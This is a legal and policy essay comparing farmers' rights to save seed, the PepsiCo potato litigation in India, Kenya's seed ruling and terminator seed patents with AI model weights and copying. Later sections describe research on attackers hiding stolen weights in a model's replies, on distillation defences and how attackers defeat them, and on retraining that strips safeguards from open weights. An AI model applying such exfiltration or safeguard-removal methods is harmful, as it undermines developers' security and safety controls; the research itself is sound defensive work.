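The European Union used this option in 1994, with conditions. Farmers may replant about twenty listed species, including wheat, barley, potatoes and oilseed rape, but not hybrids. Small farmers, defined as those whose land could produce no more than 92 tonnes of cereals, pay nothing. Larger farmers owe the breeder a reduced fee, which is half the normal licence fee unless the two sides agree on another figure. Breeders have trouble collecting it because they rarely know who replanted what. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the German farmer Schulin, that a breeder cannot demand information from a farmer without some indication that the farmer used its variety.

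The United States began with a broader exception. The 1970 Act let farmers sell saved seed to each other as long as both buyer and seller mainly grew crops for purposes other than seed. Dennis and Becky Winterboer, who farmed 800 acres in Iowa, made a business of these "brown-bag" sales. In 1990 they planted 265 acres with two soybean varieties protected by Asgrow, a seed company, and sold the entire saleable crop as seed, 10,529 bushels in all, enough to plant about 10,000 acres. They charged an average of $8.70 a bushel, while Asgrow had charged them more than $16.

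A federal appeals court thought the Act allowed a farmer to sell up to half of a crop this way. The US Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one, in *Asgrow Seed Co. v. Winterboer* (1995). Justice Scalia concluded that a farmer could sell only seed he had saved to replant his own land. He could sell that seed if his plans changed, but he could not grow a crop for the seed market. Justice Stevens dissented, partly because he thought courts should read limits on an owner's normal freedom to sell goods narrowly.

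Congress had already restricted farmers more than Scalia did. A 1994 amendment, which also brought American law into line with UPOV 1991, removed the right to sell saved seed of newly protected varieties from April 1995. Farmers kept the right to replant saved seed on their own farms.

That remaining right is of little use to a farmer who grows patented soybeans. Since *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer*, American farmers have been able to replant only if the seller chose the weaker plant variety protection over a patent and did not forbid replanting by contract. The EU's 1998 directive on biotechnological inventions extended the farmers' exception to patented seed.

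### Why breeders want narrow exceptions

Breeders have a good argument against letting farmers sell saved seed, and the Winterboers illustrate it best. They sold seed of Asgrow's varieties for little more than half Asgrow's price, and they paid nothing toward the cost of breeding those varieties beyond the price of their first bags. A few farms like theirs could have supplied a whole district.

Replanting on one's own farm costs the breeder less revenue but raises the same problem. A farmer who buys wheat seed once can grow it for years, so the breeder has to recover its costs from the first sale. Hybrids avoid the problem because their saved seed performs poorly. Breeders therefore argue that a generous privilege will push investment away from crops that breed true.

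Breeders can earn income from a variety without forbidding farmers to replant it. Australian wheat breeders collect a royalty on each tonne of grain that farmers deliver, including grain grown from saved seed. The EU's reduced fee has a similar purpose. These schemes require good records of who grew which variety, and farmers must accept paying every year.

### India's broader right and the PepsiCo potatoes

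World Trade Organization rules require members to protect plant varieties through patents, a system of their own design, or both. India designed its own system, the Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act of 2001. Section 39(1)(iv) lets farmers keep, replant, swap, give away or sell what they harvest, including seed of a protected variety, as they could before the Act. They cannot sell branded seed, meaning seed in a package labelled as the protected variety. *Farmers' Rights Under India's Plant Variety Protection Regime*, an article by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, describes this privilege as broad but operating alongside the breeder's exclusive rights.

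The Winterboers' sales in plain bags would probably have been lawful under the Indian section. The American exception covers only seed descended from seed the farmer obtained legitimately, while the Indian section has no such condition. Indian patent law also excludes plants and seeds, so a breeder cannot use a patent on the variety to get around the privilege.

PepsiCo India registered the potato FL 2027, also known as FC5, under the Act in February 2016. It contains about 80 percent water instead of the usual 85 percent, which makes it better for making chips. The company licensed farmers to grow it and bought back their crop. In 2018 and 2019 the company sued farmers in the state of Gujarat who were growing the potato without a licence. Down To Earth's *Historic win for farmer seed rights* describes these as the first such infringement suits against farmers in India.

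Reports differ on how much PepsiCo sought from the Gujarat potato farmers it sued. Rediff's *PepsiCo to withdraw lawsuit against Gujarat potato farmers* (2019) counted eleven farmers, two of whom PepsiCo had sued earlier. The company sought between 2 million and 10 million rupees from the other nine. BakeryandSnacks' *Lay off the potatoes* (2019) reported that four farmers sued in April 2019 faced claims of 10.5 million rupees each. Later reports that PepsiCo sought more than 10 million from every farmer probably generalise from those four. CBS News' *Pepsi withdraws lawsuit against Indian farmers over potato used in Lay's chips* put the claim at about $143,000 for each farmer, whose farms were a few acres.

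The farmers were under pressure before any trial. A court in Ahmedabad granted an interim order against them on 9 April 2019 without hearing them first, according to LawStreet Journal's *PepsiCo Sues Farmers For Growing Lays Variety Potatoes, Hearing Today*. A farmers' group alleged that PepsiCo hired detectives who posed as buyers, filmed secretly and took samples from the fields. PepsiCo offered to settle if the farmers joined its growing programme or agreed to grow other potatoes. Bipin Patel, one of the four farmers, said he and his neighbours mostly planted seed saved from the previous harvest, but The Daily Star's *PepsiCo sues four Indian farmers for using its patented Lay's potatoes* reports that he did not explain how he obtained this variety.

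PepsiCo said it was protecting the thousands of farmers who grew the potato under contract. This argument is weaker than Asgrow's, because PepsiCo used the variety to secure potatoes for its own chips and did not depend on selling seed to the public. It was more likely concerned that unlicensed growers could supply rival chip makers, though it did not say so. In a letter to the agriculture ministry, 194 activists called the suits untenable. A national farmers' forum threatened to boycott Lay's, and a Hindu nationalist group close to the ruling party accused PepsiCo of coercion. After talks with the government, PepsiCo agreed on 2 May 2019, midway through a general election, to withdraw the suits. No court had decided whether section 39(1)(iv) protected the farmers.

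Kavitha Kuruganti, a farmers' rights activist, then applied to have the registration cancelled. The Act lets any interested person do this, and one of the grounds is that the grant is not in the public interest. The government authority that administers the Act revoked the registration in December 2021. Mohan (2021) observed in *Looking at PPVFR Authority's cancellation of Pepsico India's Extant Potato Variety Protection* that the media hailed this as a historic win for farmers.

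Most of the authority's reasons concerned paperwork. Agarwal and Mani (2024), in *Plant variety protection*, explain that the potato's breeder, Robert Hoopes, had assigned his rights to an American affiliate of PepsiCo. The deed lacked the required stamp and a witness's signature, and no document transferred the rights to PepsiCo India. The authority also accepted the public-interest ground. Kerala Kaumudi's *PepsiCo's IPR on FL 2027 potato variety revoked* quotes the authority's criticism that the registrar's breach of the rules had caused hardship to farmers.

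PepsiCo appealed to the Delhi High Court, where Justice Navin Chawla upheld the revocation in July 2023 on narrower grounds. PepsiCo had given 2009 as the year of first sale, although the potato had been sold in Chile since 2002, and it had left blank the form meant to prove its right to apply. Chawla rejected the argument that the registration was against the public interest, reasoning that even frivolous lawsuits would not make it so. The Act's wording supports him, because this ground for revocation concerns the grant of the certificate, and PepsiCo sued the farmers two years after the grant.

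Two judges of the same court reversed the revocation in January 2024. They held that the authority could revoke a registration only if the applicant or the variety had been ineligible, and that PepsiCo's mistakes had not affected eligibility. For instance, PepsiCo had fifteen years from the first sale to apply, so its application was on time whether that sale was in 2002 or 2009. According to the legal publisher SCC Online, the judges also found that Kuruganti had pointed to the lawsuits without proving that any was vexatious.

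The Supreme Court of India made the final decision in *Kavitha Kuruganti v. PepsiCo India Holdings Pvt. Ltd* (2026), a short order of 5 August. The court left the registration in place and agreed that suing to protect a statutory right is not in itself intimidation. It would not stop PepsiCo from suing, but because Kuruganti was acting for farmers generally, it added that any farmer the company sued could claim the protection of section 39(1)(iv) and prove that it applied.

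Shagun (2026), in *SC upholds PepsiCo's potato variety registration*, reported that Kuruganti called the decision "deeply disappointing" because farmers would still have to establish their rights in court. The objection is reasonable, since a farmer with a few acres who faces a claim for 10 million rupees and an order against selling the crop may settle even with a sound defence. But Kuruganti's remedy of cancelling the registration was drastic, because it would have removed PepsiCo's rights against everyone, including rival companies that section 39 does not protect. Parliament could help farmers more directly by making the breeder prove that the exception does not apply, or by requiring a hearing before any interim order.

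The scope of the right also remains unsettled. Kuruganti's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, argued that farmers may grow and sell seed of any protected variety as long as they do not sell it as branded seed, according to Business Today's *Who owns the potato in your chips* (2026). The section's wording supports that reading, and Rural Voice's *Supreme Court Verdict on PepsiCo-Potato Farmers Disappointing* reports that PepsiCo told the judges it would let farmers exercise their rights under the section. But the judges did not decide whether the section covers a farmer who obtained the first potatoes without the breeder's consent. That could well be the main question in the next lawsuit.

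### Kenya and the plant treaty

In Kenya, farmers went to court first, challenging parts of the Seeds and Plant Varieties Act on both the seed trade and plant breeders' rights. Under the trade rules, only registered merchants could sell seed, and the seed had to be certified. Offenders faced up to two years in prison or a fine of one million shillings, about $7,700. These rules applied even to indigenous seed in which no company had rights.

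The breeders' rights part allowed farmers to use saved seed of protected varieties "within reasonable limits", the phrase used in Article 15(2) of the 1991 UPOV convention. Kenya had ratified that convention in 2016 (Kabau 2026, *The Enduring African Commons of Plant Genetic Resources*).

The government defended the Act as necessary for quality and productivity. AM 920 The Answer's *Kenyan court declares law banning seed sharing unconstitutional* adds that the Act was meant to curb counterfeit seed, which was causing agricultural losses. Counterfeit seed is a real problem because buyers cannot tell good seed from bad by looking at it, but that does not justify punishing neighbours who swap seed they both know, as members of Kenya's community seed banks do.

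Fifteen small farmers from such seed banks brought the case. On 27 November 2025, Justice Rhoda Rutto of the High Court at Machakos ruled for them, finding six sections of the Act and eight rules unconstitutional. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, sets out her reasons in *Landmark Victory for Kenya's Small-Scale Farmers*. Kenya's constitution requires the state to protect indigenous seeds, and she treated saving and sharing them as an indigenous technology. She found that criminalising the informal seed system violated farmers' right to food by making them dependent on commercial breeders, and that the 75,000-shilling merchant registration fee indirectly discriminated against the poor. She also struck down provisions that gave breeders exclusive control over reproducing and selling protected varieties.

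Wambugu Wanjohi, a lawyer for the Law Society of Kenya, which supported the farmers, defends the ruling at length in *Beyond Breeder Rights* (2026), writing that the clause on saved seed in effect forced farmers to buy seed every year. The clause allowed some replanting, so a better objection is that farmers could not know in advance which limits a court would find reasonable.

The ruling may not last, because the Attorney General and the Kenya Plant Health Inspectorate Service, which enforces the Act, have appealed against all of it. The inspectorate also sought to suspend the judgment during the appeal. Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute* reported relief for the farmers after the Court of Appeal considered the matter in March 2026. If the ruling stands, Kenya may struggle to provide the minimum breeder's right that UPOV 1991 requires.

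The farmers also relied on Article 9 of the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted in 2001. Under Article 9.2, governments should protect farmers' traditional knowledge, share benefits fairly and involve farmers in decisions. Article 9.3 preserves any rights farmers have to save, use, exchange and sell farm-saved seed, "subject to national law". Because that condition lets each government decide how far the right extends, an American farmer cannot use Article 9 to escape a patent. The Kenyan farmers had a stronger argument under Article 9 because their constitution makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law and separately protects food and culture.

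### The American proposal

The proposed Fair Seeds for Farmers Act would restore much of what American farmers lost to patents and contracts. According to the Organic Consumers Association's campaign page *Tell Congress to pass the Fair Seeds for Farmers Act*, the bill would bar companies from using contracts to prevent farmers from saving seed or to restrict research and breeding. It would also make the plant statutes of 1930 and 1970 the only source of intellectual property in seeds and plants, so companies could get no new utility patents on them.

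Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a summary of the bill in July 2026. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

Even if the bill passed, farmers would wait years for its full effect because it would not cancel existing patents. The campaign page also says that the older statutes let farmers save seed to replant and sell. However, farmers lost the right to sell saved seed in 1994, so giving the 1970 Act precedence in its present form would restore the right to replant but not the right to make brown-bag sales.

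### Is there an equivalent for users of AI models?

A hospital or software company may build its work around an AI model that the developer later withdraws. A counterpart to the farmers' privilege would let such a user keep running the model, adapt it for its own purposes, and move it to another supplier or to the user's own computers. As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted such a right, and there are few proposals for one. Some existing laws cover parts of it, but legislators wrote them for other products, and their application to model weights is an inference.

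EU software law comes closest to protecting someone who already has a copy. A lawful user of a computer program may make a necessary backup and study how the program works, and a contract cannot remove either right. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a computer program. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the user needs no exception from it, and only the licence contract restricts copying and study.

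Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch to a competitor or to their own machines. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented servers should be able to take the model with it. A customer of a closed model could take its own data and the model's answers, but the Act excludes the provider's trade secrets, so the weights would stay with the provider. Any fine-tuning changes the customer had paid for would probably stay too, since they are part of the weights or useless without them.

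American bankruptcy law gives a narrower right to continue. Since 1988, a company with a licence to use intellectual property has been able to keep using it when the owner goes bankrupt and abandons the contract, provided the company keeps paying. The statute's definition of intellectual property includes both trade secrets and plant varieties. A hospital with a licence to hold and run a developer's private weights could plausibly rely on this right. A hospital that only sends questions to the developer's servers is buying a service, so the right probably wouldn't apply.

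Otherwise, users depend on what developers choose to offer. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. Anthropic promised that November to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but not to keep them available to customers. A European citizens' initiative on video games went further, gathering more than a million signatures for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable after ending support for them. It did not cover AI models, though the complaint is similar.

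A user's right to keep using a model would be easiest to justify for open-weight models. Someone who lawfully downloaded a model could keep running and fine-tuning it for internal use even if the developer later changed the licence. This would do the developer little harm, because it has already released the weights. Judging by American seed law, developers would use their licences to remove this right unless legislators forbade it.

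Farmers' right to replant is much harder to extend to hosted models, because a farmer already has the seed but a customer of a hosted model has no copy to save. The developer would have to hand over the weights, which would end their secrecy and the developer's ability to withdraw a model that proved dangerous, or keep the model running on expensive computers for a shrinking number of users. It would be more reasonable to require developers to give long notice and continue paid access for a fixed period. The EU's fee for saved seed is a precedent for charging users, but half price might not be enough, because serving an old model has running costs that a wheat breeder doesn't have.

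## Can the limit on copying be built into the thing itself?

Seed companies sued Vernon Bowman and the Duffys over soybeans, which breed true, so a farmer loses little by replanting them. Maize gives the companies less trouble because most commercial maize is hybrid, and a farmer who replants its seed harvests noticeably less. In the 1990s an American seed company and the US government tried to engineer a stricter limit on replanting into other crops. AI developers are now attempting something similar with their models' answers and weights.

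### Why saved hybrid seed yields less

A maize plant carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. To make a hybrid, breeders first inbreed two separate lines for several generations, until the two copies of nearly every gene in a line are identical. Inbreeding weakens the lines because harmful versions of genes no longer have a good second copy to mask them. Crossing the lines restores vigour in the offspring, since one parent usually supplies a good version where the other lacks it. This is the most widely accepted explanation of hybrid vigour, though geneticists regard it as incomplete.

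Suppose a hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and each of its inbred parents yields 4. Wherever the parents differ, the hybrid has one version of the gene from each, written Aa. When hybrid plants pollinate one another, a quarter of their offspring inherit AA, half inherit Aa and a quarter inherit aa. Half of the mixed pairs have gone, and about half of the hybrid's six-tonne advantage goes with them. The next crop therefore averages about 7 tonnes. Morris, Risopoulos and Beck (1999), in *Genetic Change in Farmer-Recycled Maize Seed*, give the general formula, in which F1 is the hybrid's yield, P1 and P2 are the parents' yields, and F2 is the yield from saved seed:

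F2 = ¼ (P1 + P2 + 2 × F1) = ¼ (4 + 4 + 20) = 7

The formula assumes that plants pollinate themselves. In maize, wind carries pollen from plant to plant, but the result is the same for a hybrid of two fully inbred lines because every plant in the field is genetically identical.

The loss is smaller when a hybrid has more inbred ancestors. With four, the farmer loses only a quarter of the six-tonne advantage and harvests 8.5 tonnes. In experiments in 1935, saved seed from two-parent hybrids yielded 29.5 percent less than the original, close to the predicted 31 percent, and saved seed from four-parent hybrids yielded 15.8 percent less, close to the predicted 15.3 percent.

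At first, breeders had to use the four-parent kind. The geneticist George Shull showed in the early 1900s that crossing two inbred lines gave vigorous maize, but the weak parents produced so little seed that it would have cost more than the extra harvest was worth. In the 1910s Donald Jones, a breeder in Connecticut, proposed crossing two pairs of lines and then crossing their offspring, which were vigorous enough to produce plenty of seed. Henry A. Wallace founded the company that became Pioneer on hybrid seed in 1926, and hybrids covered nearly all of the US Corn Belt by the end of the 1930s (Curry 2023, *Breeding confusion*). By the formula above, Jones's method made hybrid seed affordable but also reduced the loss from replanting it. Farmers still bought new seed each year, which suggests that a moderate loss was enough to deter replanting.

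Poor farmers often save and replant hybrid seed despite the drop in yield. In trials in Malawi, a hybrid called MH17 yielded about 5.0 tonnes a hectare from fresh seed and 4.0 from seed saved once. Seed saved a second time did no worse and still yielded over 50 percent more than the local variety, so replanting made sense for a farmer who could not afford new seed. In Zimbabwe, however, the yield of the popular hybrid SR52 fell 41 percent, to below that of ordinary improved varieties that farmers could save freely. Morris and colleagues found that yields usually settle after the first drop, so a farmer who keeps replanting does not face a similar loss every year.

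Hybrids also suit only some crops. Maize works well because one kernel produces many more and breeders can control pollination by removing the tassels. Wheat pollinates itself, and according to Curry, hybrids covered only about 0.2 percent of the world's wheat area in the 2010s, despite breeding programmes since the 1950s. Hybrid rice has been more successful and accounts for more than half of Chinese rice production. Because hybrid maize discourages seed saving even without legal restrictions, economists later used it as a comparison group when measuring the effects of legal rights on other crops.

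### How the terminator patent worked

In March 1998 the US Patent Office issued patent 5,723,765 to the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company in Mississippi. The patent covered a way to make a crop whose harvested seed would not sprout. Campaigners named it terminator technology. The formal term, genetic use restriction technology (GURT), covers any engineered genes that make saved seed sterile or switch off its added trait.

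A company that wants to sell such seed must first multiply it for several generations to have enough to sell. The sterility therefore has to stay off until the company turns it on, and then take effect one generation later. Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues proposed four pieces of DNA to do this in *Control of plant gene expression*.

The toxin gene comes from soapwort, a flowering plant, and its product stops a cell from making proteins. The inventors joined the gene to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that turns a gene on. They chose a cotton promoter that works only in the last stages of seed development.

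A blocking sequence sits between the promoter and the toxin gene and keeps the gene off.

An enzyme can remove that block. It recognises a short marker at each end of the blocking sequence and cuts out everything between them. The plant carries the gene for this enzyme but does not normally use it.

A repressor, a protein that the plant makes all the time, keeps the enzyme's gene off. The antibiotic tetracycline disables the repressor.

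While the company multiplies its stock, the repressor keeps the block in place and the seed is fertile. Just before sale, the company treats the seed with tetracycline. The plant's cells then make the enzyme, which cuts out the block and leaves the toxin gene next to its promoter. The promoter is still inactive, so the farmer's seed sprouts and the crop grows normally. Months later, as the new seeds ripen, the promoter turns on and the toxin kills their embryos. The farmer can sell or eat the grain but cannot grow a crop from it. In the inventors' preferred design, the block is the repressor's gene, so cutting it out also removes the repressor and makes the system less likely to switch off again.

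The patent also describes a version that needs no chemical. One parent plant carries the blocked toxin gene and the other carries the enzyme's gene. Each parent is fertile alone, and crossing them brings the two genes together in the seed the company sells.

In their examples, Oliver and colleagues built the separate parts and put them into tobacco and cotton, but described the complete system as still to be produced by crossing plants.

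The same kind of switch can control a trait instead of fertility. Saved seed would then grow, but without its insect resistance, for example, or with the resistance off until the farmer sprayed a chemical bought from the company. This restriction is milder and a fairer match to what the company invented. Monsanto added herbicide tolerance to soybeans that farmers and public breeders had improved for generations. If saved seed loses only the tolerance, the farmer can still grow ordinary soybeans. If it is sterile, the farmer also loses the use of the plant itself, which Monsanto did not invent.

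### The case for sterile seed, and the case against it

Sterile seed would have spared Monsanto most of its 145 lawsuits. Bowman's beans from the grain elevator would not have sprouted, and Bayer would have had no reason to send inspectors into Caleb Duffy's fields. Farmers would have avoided the investigations and secret settlements that the Center for Food Safety condemned. Companies might have invested more in crops such as wheat and soybeans, for which hybrids work poorly, and in countries where seed patents are weak or unavailable.

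The patent lists other benefits of sterile grain, which can't sprout in storage, come up as a weed in the next year's crop, or establish itself outside the field. Later researchers have extended the containment argument. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 review, describes the technology as particularly promising for crops that growers multiply from cuttings, such as poplar, because these growers don't need the seed. That would avoid the main objection to the technology.

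The main objection to sterile seed is that it would make farmers dependent on the seller. Farmers in many poor countries plant mostly seed that they have saved or exchanged, and a farmer who mistakes sterile grain for seed could lose a season's crop. Supporters reply that hybrid maize already sends farmers back to the seller every year. But hybrid maize gives farmers a larger harvest, and they can still replant its grain in a bad year, as farmers in Malawi could do to their advantage. A sterile variety may yield no more than a fertile one, and its grain can't be replanted. The technology would also reach beyond any single crop, and ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998) warned within weeks that the patent applied to plants of every species, including those bred by conventional methods.

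Pollen from a treated crop can also harm neighbours, because it can carry the active toxin gene. If it fertilises a neighbour's plants, the resulting seeds will die, so a neighbour who saves seed will find that some of it does not sprout. The damage ends there because a dead seed passes nothing on, which is why the technology is useful for containment. But a seed that absorbs too little of the chemical grows into a fertile plant, which spreads its engineered genes like any other. A company would have to treat millions of seeds almost perfectly to rely on sterility for containment.

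Cost may also have counted against the idea. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, a 2020 review, notes that a GURT crop needs an outside chemical, costs more, and is harder to propagate.

### The pledge and the moratorium

Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land in May 1998, two months after the patent, so it attracted most of the anger. In October 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that Monsanto would not commercialise technology that makes seed sterile. He did not rule out switches that turn off only the added trait. The purchase fell through that December, but Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, along with its interest in the patent. By then Monsanto's published version of the promise mentioned only food crops, which left out cotton, Delta and Pine Land's main business.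 A company can easily narrow a voluntary promise because nobody else has a right to enforce it.

In May 2000, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that countries approve no field tests of these technologies until there was enough scientific data to justify them, and no commercial use until countries had assessed the ecological and social effects. The members reaffirmed this in Curitiba, Brazil, in 2006. The measure is a recommendation, although people often call it a moratorium, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

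Some countries went further. The Indian Act under which PepsiCo registered its potato denies registration to varieties that contain such technology. Brazil's biosafety law of 2005 prohibits using, selling or patenting the technology.

No company has sold GURT seed anywhere. The 1998 patent no longer prevents sales, since Google's patent database lists it as expired. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (2024) attributes companies' continued reluctance to build containment into engineered organisms partly to past public controversy and uncertain US regulation. Opponents of sterile seed objected mainly because it would stop farmers from saving seed, but their opposition also discouraged work on keeping engineered genes out of the wild.

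### Keeping the weights on a server

A plant has to form a new embryo to copy itself, and an engineer can intervene at that stage. Copying a weights file involves no such stage, so developers who want a technical limit must keep the file away from users or make what users receive hard to learn from. The comparisons with seed in the rest of this section are inferences, because the research on models does not discuss seed.

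The simplest way to limit copying is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers, but this protects them much less well against intruders than against customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. A busy provider sends out so much text every day that the theft could go unnoticed.

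Their defence relies on how a model picks tokens, the small pieces of text it produces. It picks each one partly at random, using numbers generated from a known starting value, so a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have picked the same token. Even without tampering, results differ slightly because computers round numbers differently, and the researchers measured how much. An intruder who hides data in the text has to pick other tokens, which causes differences that rounding can't explain.

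On a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information an undetected intruder could send to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. That could be long enough for the developer to replace the model with a better one. The check does not prevent other kinds of theft, such as stealing a backup.

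### Answers that train rivals badly

Keeping a model's weights on a server does not prevent distillation, so researchers have tried to make the model's answers useful to readers but poor training material for a student model. Hybrid maize does something similar naturally, since the buyer gets a good crop but seed saved from it grows a poorer one.

Reasoning models are the most valuable targets because they write out the steps that lead to an answer, and a student model learns more from the steps than from the answer alone. Antidistillation sampling, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2025, alters these steps as the teacher model writes them. It uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would harm a student trained on them, and makes the teacher more likely to choose those tokens. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai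 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method cut a student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. That is a poor trade for a company whose customers pay for correct answers. Hybrid maize involves no such trade, because farmers buy it for its higher yield and the poor second generation is a by-product.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, avoided most of that drawback. They let the teacher write its reasoning normally and then had a second model rewrite it, keeping the final answer correct and the text coherent. They tried many instructions for the second model, trained stand-in students on the rewritten text, and kept the instructions that harmed those students' performance most. The teacher had 7 billion weights, and the students had between 1 and 3 billion. The rewriting reduced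 student accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, and students scored below 20 percent on two standard sets of mathematics problems.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one set and 22 percent on the other, but the rewriting model was much larger than the teacher and corrected some of its mistakes. A leading developer has no stronger model to correct its best one, so it should expect the rewriting to preserve accuracy at most. The experiments also covered only one way of training a student, and the harm might not carry over to students unlike the stand-ins.

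Developers already use simpler versions. OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In March 2026, leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company was adding descriptions of invented tools to some sessions, which would mislead a student model trained on the records. Summaries also make it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its answer, because they see less of its reasoning.

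### No agreed test

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether these defences work, because researchers have not agreed on what kind of attacker the defences should withstand. Most tests assume a rival who asks each question once and trains a student model on the unaltered replies. Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should specify how many times the attacker can query the model, how many different questions they have, and which features of the provider's interface they can use.

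The researchers tested antidistillation sampling again, with the same models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems as the original study. Cleaning up the collected answers before training was enough for an attacker to recover much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker made at least twice as many queries, the defence lost nearly all its effect at its three mildest settings. One optional feature, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, let the student recover almost fully at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

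Their best argument is that the less accurate a defence makes the teacher, the more queries the test must allow the attacker. Honest customers have to ask again when they get a wrong answer, and an attacker should be assumed to ask at least as often as they do. A method therefore can't earn a good score simply by making the product worse.

The criticism applies less directly to rewriting. Ma and colleagues tested it against two attackers more capable than the simplest one, although Libon and colleagues list it among the defences tested only against the simplest. One attacker paraphrased the collected reasoning and the other gave extra weight to its most informative steps, and both ended up with worse student models than before. Neither attacker asked additional questions or used other features of the interface, so rewriting has passed a harder test than most of its rivals but not the one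 that defeated antidistillation sampling.

### Fingerprints

A developer that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. Fingerprints identify the copy after the fact, roughly as laboratory tests on Duffy's soybeans did for Bayer. The remedy has to come from the law, which treats a distilled model quite differently from a replanted soybean.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known method of marking text. A secret key divides the teacher model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the division changes with the preceding words. The teacher favours green words too slightly for readers to notice, but a student model trained on enough of its text picks up the same preference. To test a suspected student, the owner gives it many pieces of text and measures how often it would continue with a green word. An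 unrelated model should do so about half the time.

The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the excess and the number of tests. If n is the number of tests and g the green share, the probability that an unrelated model would score so high is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For example, a green share of 51 percent over 23,000 tests gives a p of about 0.01, or one chance in a hundred.

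The researchers improved the method by favouring green words mainly where a student was likely to absorb the habit. They again used a stand-in model to judge where that was. On mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older one gave 0.09. The new method also did better on dialogue and computer code, and when the student's design differed from the stand-in's.

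That evidence would justify an investigation but is weak support for a lawsuit. An owner who tested a hundred unrelated models at this level might wrongly accuse one of them. Developers would probably mark only suspicious traffic, to spare other customers, and the signal weakened as the marked share of the student's training data fell. The experiment that varied this share used a setting so strong that the teacher solved only 52 percent of the problems.

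Ma and colleagues offer a more practical alternative, in which the rewriting model plants a secret association in 10 percent of the teacher's reasoning. A student that has learned the association gives a particular response to a particular prompt. In a hundred trials on one student with 8 billion weights, five test questions always detected the mark, with no false alarms. With a smaller student, five questions detected it only 55 percent of the time, but twenty detected it 99 percent of the time. Paraphrasing and filtering the training text did not remove the mark, and both left the student less accurate. This works better than the statistical method because the owner looks for one unlikely response instead of a slight bias across thousands of ordinary ones.

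### Released weights that resist retraining

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the user has the whole file and can work on it privately for as long as necessary. Researchers have mainly tried to stop users from retraining such models for dangerous purposes. One method, published in 2024, simulates harmful fine-tuning during the model's training and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuning fails. At first it seemed to withstand thousands of steps of retraining. Other researchers, including Peter Henderson, then found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat it. Like Libon and colleagues, they concluded that testing a defence against a fixed attack shows little about how it will hold up against the next attacker.

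A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts on biological threats from a model's training data before training it. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than models with added safeguards did. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, and a user with enough data and computing power could presumably teach it the missing material.

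Neither approach would help a developer that wanted to stop commercial rivals from building on its model. The developer would have to block useful retraining too, and the ability to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to download it. A sterile soybean is still worth growing for one season, but open weights that nobody could fine-tune would be worth much less to the developers who use them now.

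### A lock compared with a legal right

Monsanto's patent on the first Roundup Ready soybeans expired in 2015, and farmers could then replant those varieties unless another patent or a contract prevented it. If the seed had been sterile, they could not have replanted it even then. The 1998 patent on terminator technology has also expired, but any seed made with the technology would still work as designed for as long as someone sold it.

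A built-in lock also blocks uses that legislators have exempted from a right. Sterile seed would defeat both the farmers' privilege and the breeder's exemption, since a breeder who crossed the plants would get dead seed too. Breeders can physically use hybrid maize to develop new lines, and only patents and contracts such as Corteva's restrict them. This difference better explains why farmers accepted hybrids and rejected terminator seed than the claim that they failed to understand the similarity.

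Locks have one clear advantage for the people they restrain. A farmer with sterile seed cannot be sued for replanting it, and therefore needs no lawyer or money to settle. If farmers cannot afford to defend a right, as was the worry in the Gujarat potato cases, it may protect them little better than a lock would.

Legislators can also regulate technical locks on copying. Since 2001, EU copyright law has required governments to ensure that people entitled to certain exceptions, such as some teachers and libraries, can use them despite technical protection. This requirement doesn't cover material supplied on demand under a contract. A similar rule would be easier to apply to hosted models than to seed. A seed company can't make seed fertile after selling it, but an AI developer that alters its model's answers to limit copying does so on its own servers. It could stop altering them for approved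 researchers, or for everyone once the model was several years old.

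## Who may build something new from a protected original?

Plant breeders make most new varieties by crossing existing ones, so they need access to each other's varieties. Plant variety law has left them free to breed from protected varieties since 1961, though a 1991 amendment limited what they may sell. American patent law does not give them this freedom. AI developers are now arguing over a similar question, because they can build a new model by adapting a rival's weights or by training on the answers of a rival's model.

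### The breeder's exemption

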